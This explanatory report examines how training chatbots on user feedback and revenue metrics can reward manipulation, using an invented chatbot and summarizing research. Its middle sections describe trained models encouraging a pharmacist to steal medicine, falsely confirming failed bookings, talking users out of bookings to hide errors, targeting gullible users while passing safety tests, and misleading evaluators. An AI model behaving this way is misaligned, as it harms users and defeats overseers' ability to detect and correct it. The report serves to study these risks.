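After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking users weeks later has a clear advantage over collecting an immediate thumbs-up, because they know more by then. For example, they may have seen a doctor about a mole or regretted sending an angry message. Behavioral metrics can also change over time, as users' activity did in Facebook's clickbait experiment.

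The result of a satisfaction survey depends on who is asked. Suppose 1,000 people start learning algebra with each of two versions of Tansy. With the better tutor, 700 pass and leave within six months, and 95% of them are satisfied. The 300 who remain are mostly struggling, and half of them are satisfied. With the worse tutor, only 300 leave, many because they gave up, and half of those who leave are satisfied. Of the 700 who remain, 70% are satisfied. The worse tutor would score higher in a survey of active users (70% to 50%) but lower in a survey of everyone who started (64% to 81.5%).

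Collecting ratings from every user doesn't help if a user never learns that she was misled. Someone who followed a chatbot's advice not to apologize to her sister may be quite satisfied with it a year later, and blame her sister for the silence between them.

Satisfaction may also track dependence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment with chatbots adjusted internally to seek a relationship with the user to different degrees. The relationship-seeking versions raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 percentage points. People who felt more distress at being separated from the chatbot also had a stronger intention to seek such company, so a wish to return can be partly a sign of distress. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion users, identified a group of "Fulfilled Dependent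 Users". This group and a group of lonely moderate users had among the highest levels of problematic use. The survey found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness, so minutes of use would not have identified the people in difficulty either.

A company could learn more by having randomly chosen users agree to stop using the chatbot for a while. Kleinberg and colleagues cite similar experiments with social media, where people who stopped did not appear less happy and some appeared happier. But a dependent user may feel worse for the first few days without the chatbot, which would look like proof that it had been helping. The pause would have to outlast that reaction, and nobody knows how long the reaction lasts with a chatbot.

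Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than quick ratings when users eventually find out how the advice turned out, as with the mole, and when the company also asks users who have left. Exam results are better still for the tutor, but there is no equivalent for the lonely user. During the month-long OpenAI and MIT study, the average participant became slightly less lonely but also spent less time with other people. Even if the chatbot had caused both changes, someone would still have to decide whether that participant was better off.

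## Models that learn to influence the user giving the feedback

A chatbot trained on users' reactions can get a better score by giving a user what she wants, or by changing what she wants, believes or feels so that she rates it more generously. Flattering a user who enjoys flattery satisfies a preference she already had, whereas gradually persuading her that nobody else understands her creates a preference for the chatbot.

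*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines this distinction mathematically. Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes one fixed reward function. In this paper, the reward depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. A system influences a person if her θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. Training contains an incentive for influence if every highest-scoring way of behaving changes θ in this way.

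The definition also covers good influence. A tutor changes what a pupil believes, and the pupil usually wants that both before and after the lessons. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case, in which Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them all the time if he came to believe them. Mathematics alone can't determine whether to score the outcome by Bob's original preferences or his changed ones.

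### A two-message example

Suppose a user tells Tansy, a chatbot, that she has fallen out with a friend. Tansy can give a balanced answer, which suggests calling the friend, or a possessive one, which tells her that friends let people down and Tansy never will. At first the user is independent, and she rates the balanced answer 0.6 and the possessive one, which seems odd to her, 0.4. But a possessive answer makes her more reliant on Tansy, and from then on she rates possessive answers 0.9 and balanced ones 0.3.

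| First answer | Second answer | First rating | Second rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Balanced | Possessive | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Possessive | Balanced | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Possessive | Possessive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

If the reward for each answer is only that answer's rating, the balanced answer gets the higher reward on the first message, 0.6 against 0.4. The user stays independent, so the balanced answer also gets the higher reward on the second. If the reward is the total of both ratings, two possessive answers get more than two balanced ones, 1.3 against 1.2, because Tansy loses 0.2 on the first message but gains 0.3 on the second. Over ten messages, possessive answers total 8.5 and balanced answers 6.0.

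If changing the user lowers one rating by c and raises every later rating by g, the total is higher after more than c/g further messages. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified case in which a person has two possible states and cannot return to the first. If the average reward is even slightly higher in the changed state, changing the person gives a higher total reward over a long enough period. In their example, Bob's first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one +100, so the change raises the total reward from the third step on.

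A reward on a single answer favors whatever pleases the user in her current state. If something else has already made her reliant, the possessive answer scores 0.9 and the alternative 0.3, and the reward will tend to keep her reliant.

### How far ahead a reward looks

Researchers call training on the immediate reward alone myopic, and they call the span of later behavior that a reward counts its horizon. Myopic training removes the incentive in the example only because the user rates the first answer before it has changed her. Real users rate an answer after reading it. If the possessive answer makes her reliant while she reads, she is already reliant when she rates it, and even a single-answer reward favors influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary training on human preferences resembles this case, since people judge answers after reading them.

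A label can also cover a longer period than the training does. Chai labeled answers by whether the user then sent more messages, and Tansy's retention label is assigned after a month. Such labels credit an answer with its effects on the user during that time.

A shorter horizon is not always safer either. A longer one allows kinds of influence that take many steps and gives the system time to make up for reward it loses at first, but it can also expose harm that a shorter one hides. For example, clickbait gets clicks now but loses trust later, and according to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. This works only if the harm eventually lowers the reward, as it does when disappointed viewers leave. A user who becomes dependent on Tansy keeps coming back, so a longer horizon would increase the incentive to encourage dependence.

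*MONA* (2025) proposes a compromise. Training optimizes one step at a time, but an evaluator scores each step by judging whether it is good in the long run, not by what happens afterward. An evaluator who could see the conversation about the friend would probably mark the possessive answer down. The method works only as well as the evaluator can predict the long-term effects of each step.

### An experiment with simulated users

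In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns from ratings it can game. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another copy of that model usually played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did the rating in one setting where Llama was not realistic enough. A third model wrote tens of thousands of opening situations for four kinds of conversation.

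| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to go on with something harmful, such as gambling, drinking or violence | To encourage it |
| Booking help | A request for a flight, hotel, table or ticket, which fails because of an error that the user can't see | To claim that the booking had worked, to discourage the user from booking, or to carry on as if no error had occurred |
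| Advice on a risky step | Doubt about whether to try, say, smoking or online gambling | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the chatbot held a new batch of conversations. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth as if users had given a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had given a thumbs-down. They then updated the model with KTO, a method that learns from unpaired good and bad examples. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

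The original model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky steps, and the method could find better-scoring answers only through random variation in the model's writing. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for more cards. The trained chatbot praised the plan as clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights.

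### Targeting a few susceptible users

Not all users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to gamble, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues divided users into a "gameable" group, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and a group who preferred sound advice. The chatbot saw short profiles, like the notes a memory feature might store, that hinted at each user's group. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

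The selection rule may help explain how so few users had so much effect. The top sixteenth is 6.25% of conversations, so if every gameable user's conversation were in that group, that 2% of users would supply almost a third of the positive examples.

Some of the profiles all but described the user as gullible, so Williams and colleagues tested other cues, with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to tell them apart even faster. When the opening messages were identical, it had to infer the user's type during the conversation and often got it wrong. In that setup, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Any trait that correlates with generous ratings can apparently serve as the cue, and a chatbot with a memory feature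 has access to many traits.

Targeting makes the behavior hard to find. An engineer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from a group that makes up 2% of users. Williams and colleagues ran two standard sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on the trained models. The models often scored no worse than the original even when every user in training was gameable, and when only 2% were, they scored the same as the original. These tests use general prompts, which seldom resemble a message from a lonely gambler who trusts the chatbot's advice.

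### Remedies that helped and backfired

Mixing general safety data into every round did little to prevent the harm, even when that data made up 75% of the training examples. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried filtering with a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In therapy and political conversations, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained.

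Filtering backfired in the booking setting. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Users discover a false confirmation at the airport, but they may never learn that the chatbot raised doubts about the weather to hide an error.

The models' written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When Williams and colleagues let the therapy chatbot reason in writing before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being, although training had never scored its reasoning. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" and caution that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

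### What simulated users cannot show

The researchers built the gameable ratings into the simulation, so the experiment shows what training does with such ratings, not how often people give them. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for a user to take a harmful step and have a good experience with it. The simulated users also rate every message, while real users rate few. The Claude data in the previous section makes it more plausible that real users give such ratings, since they gave above-average ratings to conversations that had distorted their picture of reality.

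The experiment also does not show that a chatbot changes people permanently. Williams and colleagues call the behavior "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values. In the therapy-talk and politics settings, each simulated user took part in only one exchange. Training on conversations of up to ten steps did not clearly increase harm compared with one or two steps, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The claim that a long horizon increases harm, which matters most in the argument about retention, therefore rests on theory and on simulations of recommender systems.

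Later work supports a weaker version of the result. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that a model's rate of deception rose from 26.9% to 30.5% when a tenth of the users whose interactions it learned from were biased, and to 33.5% when half were. The effect in the therapy setting was much larger, though the two studies measured different things.

The April 2025 GPT-4o update is the closest known case in a live product, but the cause of the model's behavior is uncertain, and OpenAI's account doesn't cover whether the model treated susceptible users differently. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. But those platforms offer companionship and attract lonely people, so the link may be due more to their users than to their training.

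However, in a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, training on people's judgments led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were not users asking for help with their own lives, and a model usually has no information about an individual evaluator that it could exploit.

### Four premises and their objections

The argument that feedback training can produce unintended manipulation has four premises: the reward depends on the user's state, the model can affect that state, training explores answers that affect it, and nothing else penalizes those answers.

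A chatbot's reward depends on the user's state if the reward is a live rating or a return visit. But companies usually train against a fixed reward model that was trained on earlier data. Making today's user more reliant cannot raise the score, because the reward model never observes her. This is a good objection to the claim that one round of training rewards a chatbot for changing users. The objection is weaker over many rounds, because the next reward model is trained on feedback from people whom the current chatbot has already influenced. Carroll and colleagues call the result lock-in. For example, once a user believes in conspiracy theories, asking him again what he wants confirms that he wants more of them.

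Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, explain why keeping the reward rule constant does not solve this. A rule such as "one point per click" never changes, but the user who decides whether to click does. An alternative would be to score recommendations by how much the user would have liked them at the start, but that would also ignore a new interest in politics that she developed on her own.

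A model can change how users respond to what it shows them. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that chose 30 political articles for each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. In the simulation, seeing an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own. With left-wing users, the recommender first tested their tastes, then showed them mostly right-wing articles. They seldom clicked on these, but seeing them made them more likely to click on the left-wing articles it recommended later. The recommender found a similar strategy for every type of user except centrists.

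The researchers acknowledge that they built the polarization into the simulation. The simulation shows that a learning system can find and use such an effect if one exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people. For chatbots, Cheng and colleagues' experiments with agreeing replies are better evidence, but they measured people's judgments immediately afterward. Whether chatbots change what people want over months is much less certain.

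An incentive has no effect if training never finds the behavior that it rewards. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists limited data, too little training and low capacity among the reasons a system may not act on an incentive. Williams and colleagues showed that in short conversations, random variation is enough for training to find the rewarded behavior. A plan that loses ratings for twenty messages and gains them afterward would be far harder to find, and their ten-step runs suggest that current methods struggle even with much shorter plans.

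Selection between versions might produce such plans even if training does not. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner would not discover it even with unlimited training. They built a game in which a program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Programs trained only on the current round's reward ignored the later gain, as intended. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of programs from the best fifth. Cooperation often spread, because programs that happened to cooperate scored better over time.

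An A/B test could do the same for a chatbot if one candidate happened to make its users more reliant on it. But in Krueger and colleagues' game, the effect was strongest with large populations and frequent selection. Tansy compares five candidates every two months, so finding such a strategy through selection would be slow.

A chatbot's score can also improve because its audience changes. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, users who disliked the top article became less likely to return, and the audience usually ended up with only one type of user. Selection between programs made this happen faster. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving programs between groups of users, so that no program could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service. A chatbot company that moved its test users between versions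 in this way could no longer measure how many stayed with each one.

The argument is most open to challenge where it assumes that nothing else in training penalizes harmful responses. User ratings were the only reward in Williams and colleagues' main experiments, but companies such as Meta and OpenAI combine several rewards. If a helpfulness reward had scored the pharmacist's conversation, it would probably have rated advice on stealing medicine very low. The general safety data did little because it did not cover the conversations in which the harm occurred. A reward meant to offset user ratings therefore has to score the same conversations that users rate. It also has to detect the harm, and it may fail to, as the filter did in the booking setting.

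A company could also penalize a model for changing users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on past behavior to predict how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender, and compared this with how they would develop under random recommendations. In simulation, training for long-term engagement pushed users' tastes toward one point, and training for immediate engagement did so to a lesser extent. A recommender penalized for moving tastes away from the random baseline avoided such shifts and still kept users engaged. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of random recommendations. The closest baseline would be people who don't use it, and a company has little data about them.

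## What subscriptions, usage fees and advertising reward

The value of one more message to a chatbot company depends on who pays the company and for what. Every answer costs money to generate, and a customer on a flat monthly plan pays the same whether she sends ten messages or a thousand. Yet a company that launches whichever version of its chatbot people use most has usually assumed that more use means more money.

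### One more message

For a company that cares only about profit, the gain from one more message is

gain = m − c + Δp · V

where m is the income that the message brings in directly, c is the cost of answering it, Δp is the change in the chance that the user will be a paying customer next month, and V is the profit from a paying customer over the time she stays.

Suppose a typical answer from Tansy, the invented chatbot, is 500 tokens long (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and costs half a cent to generate. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 40 messages a week costs about $0.87 a month to serve, which leaves about $19. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, they stay for ten months on average, and V is about $190. Developers pay $20 per million tokens, or one cent for a typical answer. Digiday's *Why OpenAI's ad business is still a work in progress* (2026) cites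 a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that ChatGPT will earn $0.002 per query from advertising in 2026 and $0.041 in 2030.

| Who sends the message | Direct income | Cost | Immediate gain | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | 0 | 0.5¢ | −0.5¢ | Positive if the message raises the chance of renewal by more than 1 in 38,000 |
| Free user, no ads | 0 | 0.5¢ | −0.5¢ | Positive if it raises the chance of an upgrade by more than 1 in 38,000 |
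| Developer who pays by usage | 1.0¢ | 0.5¢ | +0.5¢ | Doubles if the answer is twice as long |
| Employee on a company contract | 0 | 0.5¢ | −0.5¢ | Positive if it helps persuade the employer to renew |
| Free user with ads, 2026 forecast | 0.2¢ | 0.5¢ | −0.3¢ | +3.6¢ at the 2030 forecast |

Tansy's monthly renewal rate of 90% is realistic, since it would keep 28% of subscribers for a year. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card payments by 174 million US consumers to show that the major AI companies keep between 20% and 45% of their paying customers for a year. CBS News reports that the bank PNC found an average subscription length of seven months and took it as a sign of loyalty, but if the same share of people cancelled every month, that average would leave only about 16% after a year.

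A subscriber's extra message loses money unless it makes her more likely to renew, but an increase of 1 in 38,000 is enough, and no experiment could detect so small a change from a single message. Managers can see only that active subscribers renew more often than inactive ones, which can mislead them into concluding that anything that increases activity is worth its cost.

Heavy users can cost more than they pay. On these figures, $20 pays for 4,000 short answers a month. According to KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), a $20 ChatGPT Plus plan allows up to 1,280 messages a day. A subscriber who sent Tansy that many every day would cost $192 a month. Long coding tasks use up a plan's allowance much faster than short messages, so companies limit them. According to Malik's *OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage*, subscribers reached their limits 25% to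 40% sooner after OpenAI corrected a billing error in November 2026 that had undercounted use of its newest models. A profit-seeking company would want a subscriber near her limit to get shorter answers and send fewer messages.

Advertising income also depends on what the message is about. With an average of 0.2 cents per message, perhaps one message in twenty is about something to buy and earns 4 cents, while the rest earn nothing. Tansy would then gain 3.5 cents from a question about running shoes and lose half a cent on a request for help with a letter of condolence. At today's rates, an advertising-funded chatbot would profit much more from shopping questions than from long chats, unless the chats bring people back to shop.

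eMarketer also expects annual advertising income per ChatGPT user to rise from $3.50 in 2026 to $60 in 2030. If both forecasts cover the same users, the average user would send about 1,750 queries in 2026 and 1,460 in 2030. All the growth would come from earning more on each query.

### Free users and the upgrade

A chatbot without advertising still has a reason to increase free use, because most of its subscribers start as free users. Suppose 1,000 free users of Tansy each send 40 messages a week, and serving them costs $10,400 a year. If 5% of them subscribe during the year at $190 each, Tansy earns $9,500 and loses $900 on the group. If 6% subscribe, it earns $11,400 and makes a profit of $1,000.

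People have little reason to upgrade until they want more than the free version gives them. KBIA reports that ChatGPT's free version allowed ten messages every five hours on the default model before it switched to a weaker one. Someone who sends three messages a day never reaches that limit. One user, who now pays for two chatbots, described running out of time in the middle of something. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had introduced subscriptions to keep the site usable when computing power was short, but that he saw room to quadruple the number of people who pay.

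*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models how a company decides whether to attach an ad to each query from a free user. In the model, each ad-free answer a user reads adds to their accumulated experience, which makes them more likely to stay, and they subscribe once it passes a threshold. Ads bring in money immediately but make users more likely to leave. The most profitable rule is to show an ad only when its income exceeds what an ad-free answer would add to the user's future value to the company. In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, a company that always showed ads earned more early on but ended up with fewer users and subscribers, and switching to ad-free answers later did not make up for the loss.

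Zhang and colleagues assumed that use leads to subscription, so their simulation can't confirm that it does. But a company that shares this assumption has a reason to encourage use even by people who will never see an ad. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) provide some evidence for the link. They asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI, and frequency of use predicted the amount better than anything else, including whether people used it at work or already paid for it. Frequent users may be the people who get the most out of it, though, so the finding doesn't show that getting someone to use a chatbot more makes it more valuable to her.

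The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an example of this pressure. OpenAI chose a flattering version that users preferred and came back to. It did so more than nine months before its advertising pilot began in February 2026.

### Upgrades and cancellations as metrics

Upgrades and cancellations are more closely tied to income than thumbs-up ratings are, and people take them more seriously because money is involved. But they have their own problems as measures of a chatbot's quality.

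A company can raise its upgrade rate by improving the paid version or by making the free one more frustrating. If halving Tansy's free limit raises the upgrade rate from 5% to 6%, the model hasn't improved. The model can also raise the rate without any change to the limit, by spreading an answer over more messages. Tansy delivers the running plan from the start of this report one week at a time, which takes eight messages instead of one and brings a free user closer to the limit. If Tansy were trained on upgrades, it could learn to split up answers even if nobody intended that.

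Cancellations happen at most once per subscription, and usually long after the answers that caused them. Price offers also distort the count. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI regala ChatGPT Plus* reports that, in early 2026, OpenAI offered a free month to subscribers who had started to cancel. Someone who accepts still counts as a subscriber for that month, so the cancellation rate falls even though her opinion of the chatbot has not changed.

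Egan and colleagues found that people switch between companies more around major model releases. A company can therefore gain or lose many subscribers at each launch, which gives managers a reason to choose model versions by how well they keep subscribers.

### Usage fees and company contracts

Under usage pricing, a provider's income is the price per token times the number of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that this gives the provider a reason to report more tokens than an answer needed, since the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A provider could also make the answer longer. If Tansy's answers grew from 500 to 1,000 tokens, the gain from a developer's message would rise from 0.5 to 1 cent, but each message from a subscriber would cost an extra half cent. A company that sells the same model both ways therefore has opposite incentives about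 answer length.

Developers see their bills and can move to a cheaper model, which limits how far a company can push this. OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 partly on its ability to finish demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, according to Malik.

The best evidence of inflated answers concerns intermediaries that sell access to other companies' models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, showed that a provider can make answers more than ten times longer, for example with a hidden instruction, while accuracy falls by about two percentage points on average. They then asked each of 15 services 20 questions twice, the second time with an added prompt for a longer answer. If a service is already lengthening its answers, the prompt should make little difference. Seven of the 15 showed this pattern.

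Chen and colleagues set their threshold using four open models, and they say that the result does not prove deliberate manipulation. Another possible explanation is that newer models respond less to a request for more length. All seven flagged services advertised GPT-5.4 or a later model, while the four that advertised GPT-4o mini all scored zero. Six of the seven flagged services only just reached the threshold. The audit does not test whether any developer trained a model to write more so that it could charge more.

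When a company buys a chatbot, the buyer and the users can want different things. An airline that buys Tansy to answer passengers' questions may judge it by how few of them reach a human agent or claim a refund. If Tansy's managers measure success by whether the airline renews, a passenger who gives up counts in Tansy's favor. Staff who use a chatbot at work are better protected, because an employer usually gains when they finish sooner. But an employer that judges the contract by how many staff use the chatbot would again be measuring use rather than time saved.

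### Combining advertising with subscriptions

Most large chatbot companies will probably combine several sources of income. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, asked what happens when one company with no competitors sells both advertising and subscriptions. It offers a range of plans, and each plan has a quality q, an amount of advertising α between 0 and 1, and a price T. Quality covers the model's ability, the effort it spends on an answer and the usage allowance. A user who values quality at θ, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, gets

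θ · q · (1 − δα) − T

so δ is the share of quality that she loses at the maximum amount of advertising, for example because a sponsored product comparison serves her less well. The company's cost is q²/2, and its advertising income from her is

λqα + r(α − α²/2)

Advertising income has two parts. The first grows with the assistant's quality, on the assumption that a better assistant matches ads better. The second is the income from showing ads at all. Only users know how much they value quality, so the company has to design plans that lead each user to pick the one meant for her.

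With δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.15, values from one of their illustrations, the formulas divide users into four groups:

| Users, from least to most interested in quality | Advertising | Quality compared with subscriptions alone | Result for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Maximum | No useful service in either case | No change |
| Next 42% | Maximum | Higher | Better off |
| Next 18% | Reduced | Lower | Worse off |
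| Top 15% | None | The same | Worse off, because they pay more |

With subscriptions alone, the lower half of users would get no useful service, so advertising extends access to a quarter of all users. People who pay to avoid ads are worse off because they pay more for the same plan. The middle plans have become worse, so fewer premium users would be tempted to switch down, and the company can raise the premium price. The increase is about 5% for the user who values quality most.

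Ji and colleagues also studied a legal limit on advertising. In an example where ads do heavy damage (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5, r = 0.18), users' total benefit after payment is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a ban, and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum. The cap makes the cheaper plans more useful, so the company has to offer premium users a better deal to keep them from switching. A much tighter cap removes the income that made it profitable to serve users at the bottom of the market. The result depends heavily on how much damage ads do. With the values in the table, where some users still get no useful service, a slight limit on advertising would leave users worse off in total.

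The model leaves out competition between companies. Egan and colleagues found that consumers are very sensitive to price and see AI services as increasingly close substitutes, so a real company would find it harder to raise its premium price. The assumption that quality makes ads more valuable is plausible, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they based it on company statements that don't prove it. The model also leaves out the number of messages, so it can't show whether advertising gives a company a reason to prolong conversations. It does show that a company can gain by making a plan worse for the people on it.

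### What companies have done under pressure

OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, and has continued to struggle with subscribers leaving, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Infobae's *La burbuja de OpenAI podría estallar por una fuga incontrolable de usuarios* (2026) cites internal projections that the $20 Plus plan would shrink from 44 million subscribers to 9 million during 2026, while Go, a cheaper plan with advertising, would grow from 3 million to 112 million.

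The projected total rises from 47 million to 121 million, though Infobae calls the change a flight of users. Income from the two plans would grow by about 19% if Go cost $8 a month, but would fall by about 17% at $5, the lower price Infobae gives. Advertising would then have to make up the shortfall. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) finds that people prefer an ad-supported plan as a compromise between a free one and a subscription, which is one reason the strategy might work.

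By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized income had been flat at $50 billion for two months and was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. Advertising had reached $3 billion a year, or about 6% of the total, and OpenAI planned to expand it. Digiday cites estimates that daily time per active ChatGPT user had already dropped from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between March and May. The figures don't show that ads caused the drop, and quicker answers could also have contributed.

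In the one available comparison, PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services*, the companion app Character.AI kept 47% of its paid subscribers, fewer than Google's Gemini Advanced at 60% and about the same as the search tool Perplexity at 49%. This does not support the idea that companion apps have the most loyal subscribers because companionship is not a task that gets finished. Attachment can still lead people to pay. After August 2025, users who missed GPT-4o needed a subscription to get it back. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI raised usage limits at the same time.

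### What a revenue model leaves open

Tansy's managers could try to raise renewals by rewarding answers that finish the user's task, by asking people who cancel what went wrong, or by training on a signal that predicts whether someone will return the next day. Each could increase subscription income, but they would produce quite different chatbots. The choice depends on what managers believe about users and what engineers can measure. In October 2025, the goal circulated at OpenAI was to raise daily active users by 5%, although an extra day of use by a subscriber or a free user costs the company money unless it leads to a later payment.

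In Zhang and colleagues' model, a company that gives more weight to future income shows fewer ads, with users and prices held constant. A company that has missed its targets and is preparing to go public may give future income less weight, whatever its mix of income.

Knowing how a chatbot makes money helps predict which objectives its managers will find attractive. An outsider would need to see the reward weights and the launch rules to find out which one they chose.

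## Advertising in ChatGPT and the separation of ads from answers

OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and promised that they would not change the chatbot's answers. Outsiders have to judge the promise by its wording, by what OpenAI has disclosed about its ad system, and by experiments on models whose instructions they control.

### The promises and the rollout

OpenAI announced its plan for ads in ChatGPT on January 16, 2026, together with five principles. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a critical post by the Canadian internet policy clinic CIPPIC, quotes them. OpenAI says that advertising exists to make AI more accessible. It says that ads do not influence answers and always appear separately under a label, and that conversations stay private from advertisers. Users can turn off personalization and can always get a version without ads, though they may have to pay for it.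 OpenAI also says it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue and does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

The test began on February 9 with logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer daily messages, but according to CIPPIC, Go subscribers cannot. OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics.

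CIPPIC objects that OpenAI wrote its principles in the present tense and never committed to keeping them. This objection doesn't quite hold for the promise about answers, since in February OpenAI listed independent answers, private conversations and user control as things that "will always remain true." But the February post doesn't repeat the promise about time spent.

By the end of August, when advertising reached an annual rate of $1 billion, OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers in more than 40 countries. Early advertisers paid about $60 per thousand views, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?* By August, most campaigns were priced per click or aimed at an outcome such as a purchase. OpenAI's income therefore depends more on what people do after they see an ad, which makes data about that behavior more valuable to the company.

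OpenAI's October announcement, *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), introduced image ads and more tools for measuring results. According to Marketing Brew's *OpenAI rolls out new visual ad format, measurement tools for ChatGPT ads*, OpenAI would first test the image ads with Free and Go users while they generate images. Outside firms such as Kochava can now help trace purchases to ads, and OpenAI is also testing ways to estimate how many of those purchases would have happened without the ads.

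### From a conversation to an ad

Two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described the ad system in an October 21 post, which Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* summarizes. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes one or more search queries for things the user might want to buy. If someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products, the query might be "shoes appropriate for hiking trip." The system retrieves matching ads, filters and scores them, and enters the best in an auction. Sometimes it shows no ad, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome."

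If the user has left personalization on, the orchestrator also considers nonsensitive information from past conversations. Advertisers see totals such as views, clicks and purchases, but not conversations or queries. In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, the engineers said that OpenAI trained the orchestrator to check whether an ad is useful to the user before considering its value to the advertiser. They also said that the orchestrator runs separately from the model that writes the answer.

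OpenAI describes its ad auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" on its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. In the textbook version of such an auction, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a user is planning a hike. A shoe shop bids $3 per click and has a relevance of 0.9, while a hotel bids $5 and has a relevance of 0.4. The shop wins with a score of 2.7 to the hotel's 2.0 and pays $2.22 per click (2.0 / 0.9). If the hotel had bid $7, it would have won with a score of 2.8.

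Buchodi's technical blog post *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* provides some independent evidence, based on recorded traffic between ChatGPT and the phones of people who had agreed to take part. Ads arrived as separate data objects in the same stream as the answer. After a click, a tracking program on the advertiser's site reported to OpenAI which products the visitor looked at, with an identifier that lasts 30 days. The matching was not always good, as a conversation about visiting the Great Wall brought up an ad for Chinese food delivery. The recording supports OpenAI's description of how ads reach the user, but it can't show how OpenAI trained the model that wrote the answers.

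### Five routes from ad income to a model

Ad income could influence a language model in at least five ways, and OpenAI's promises cover some of them more fully than others. The table uses Tansy to show what each would involve.

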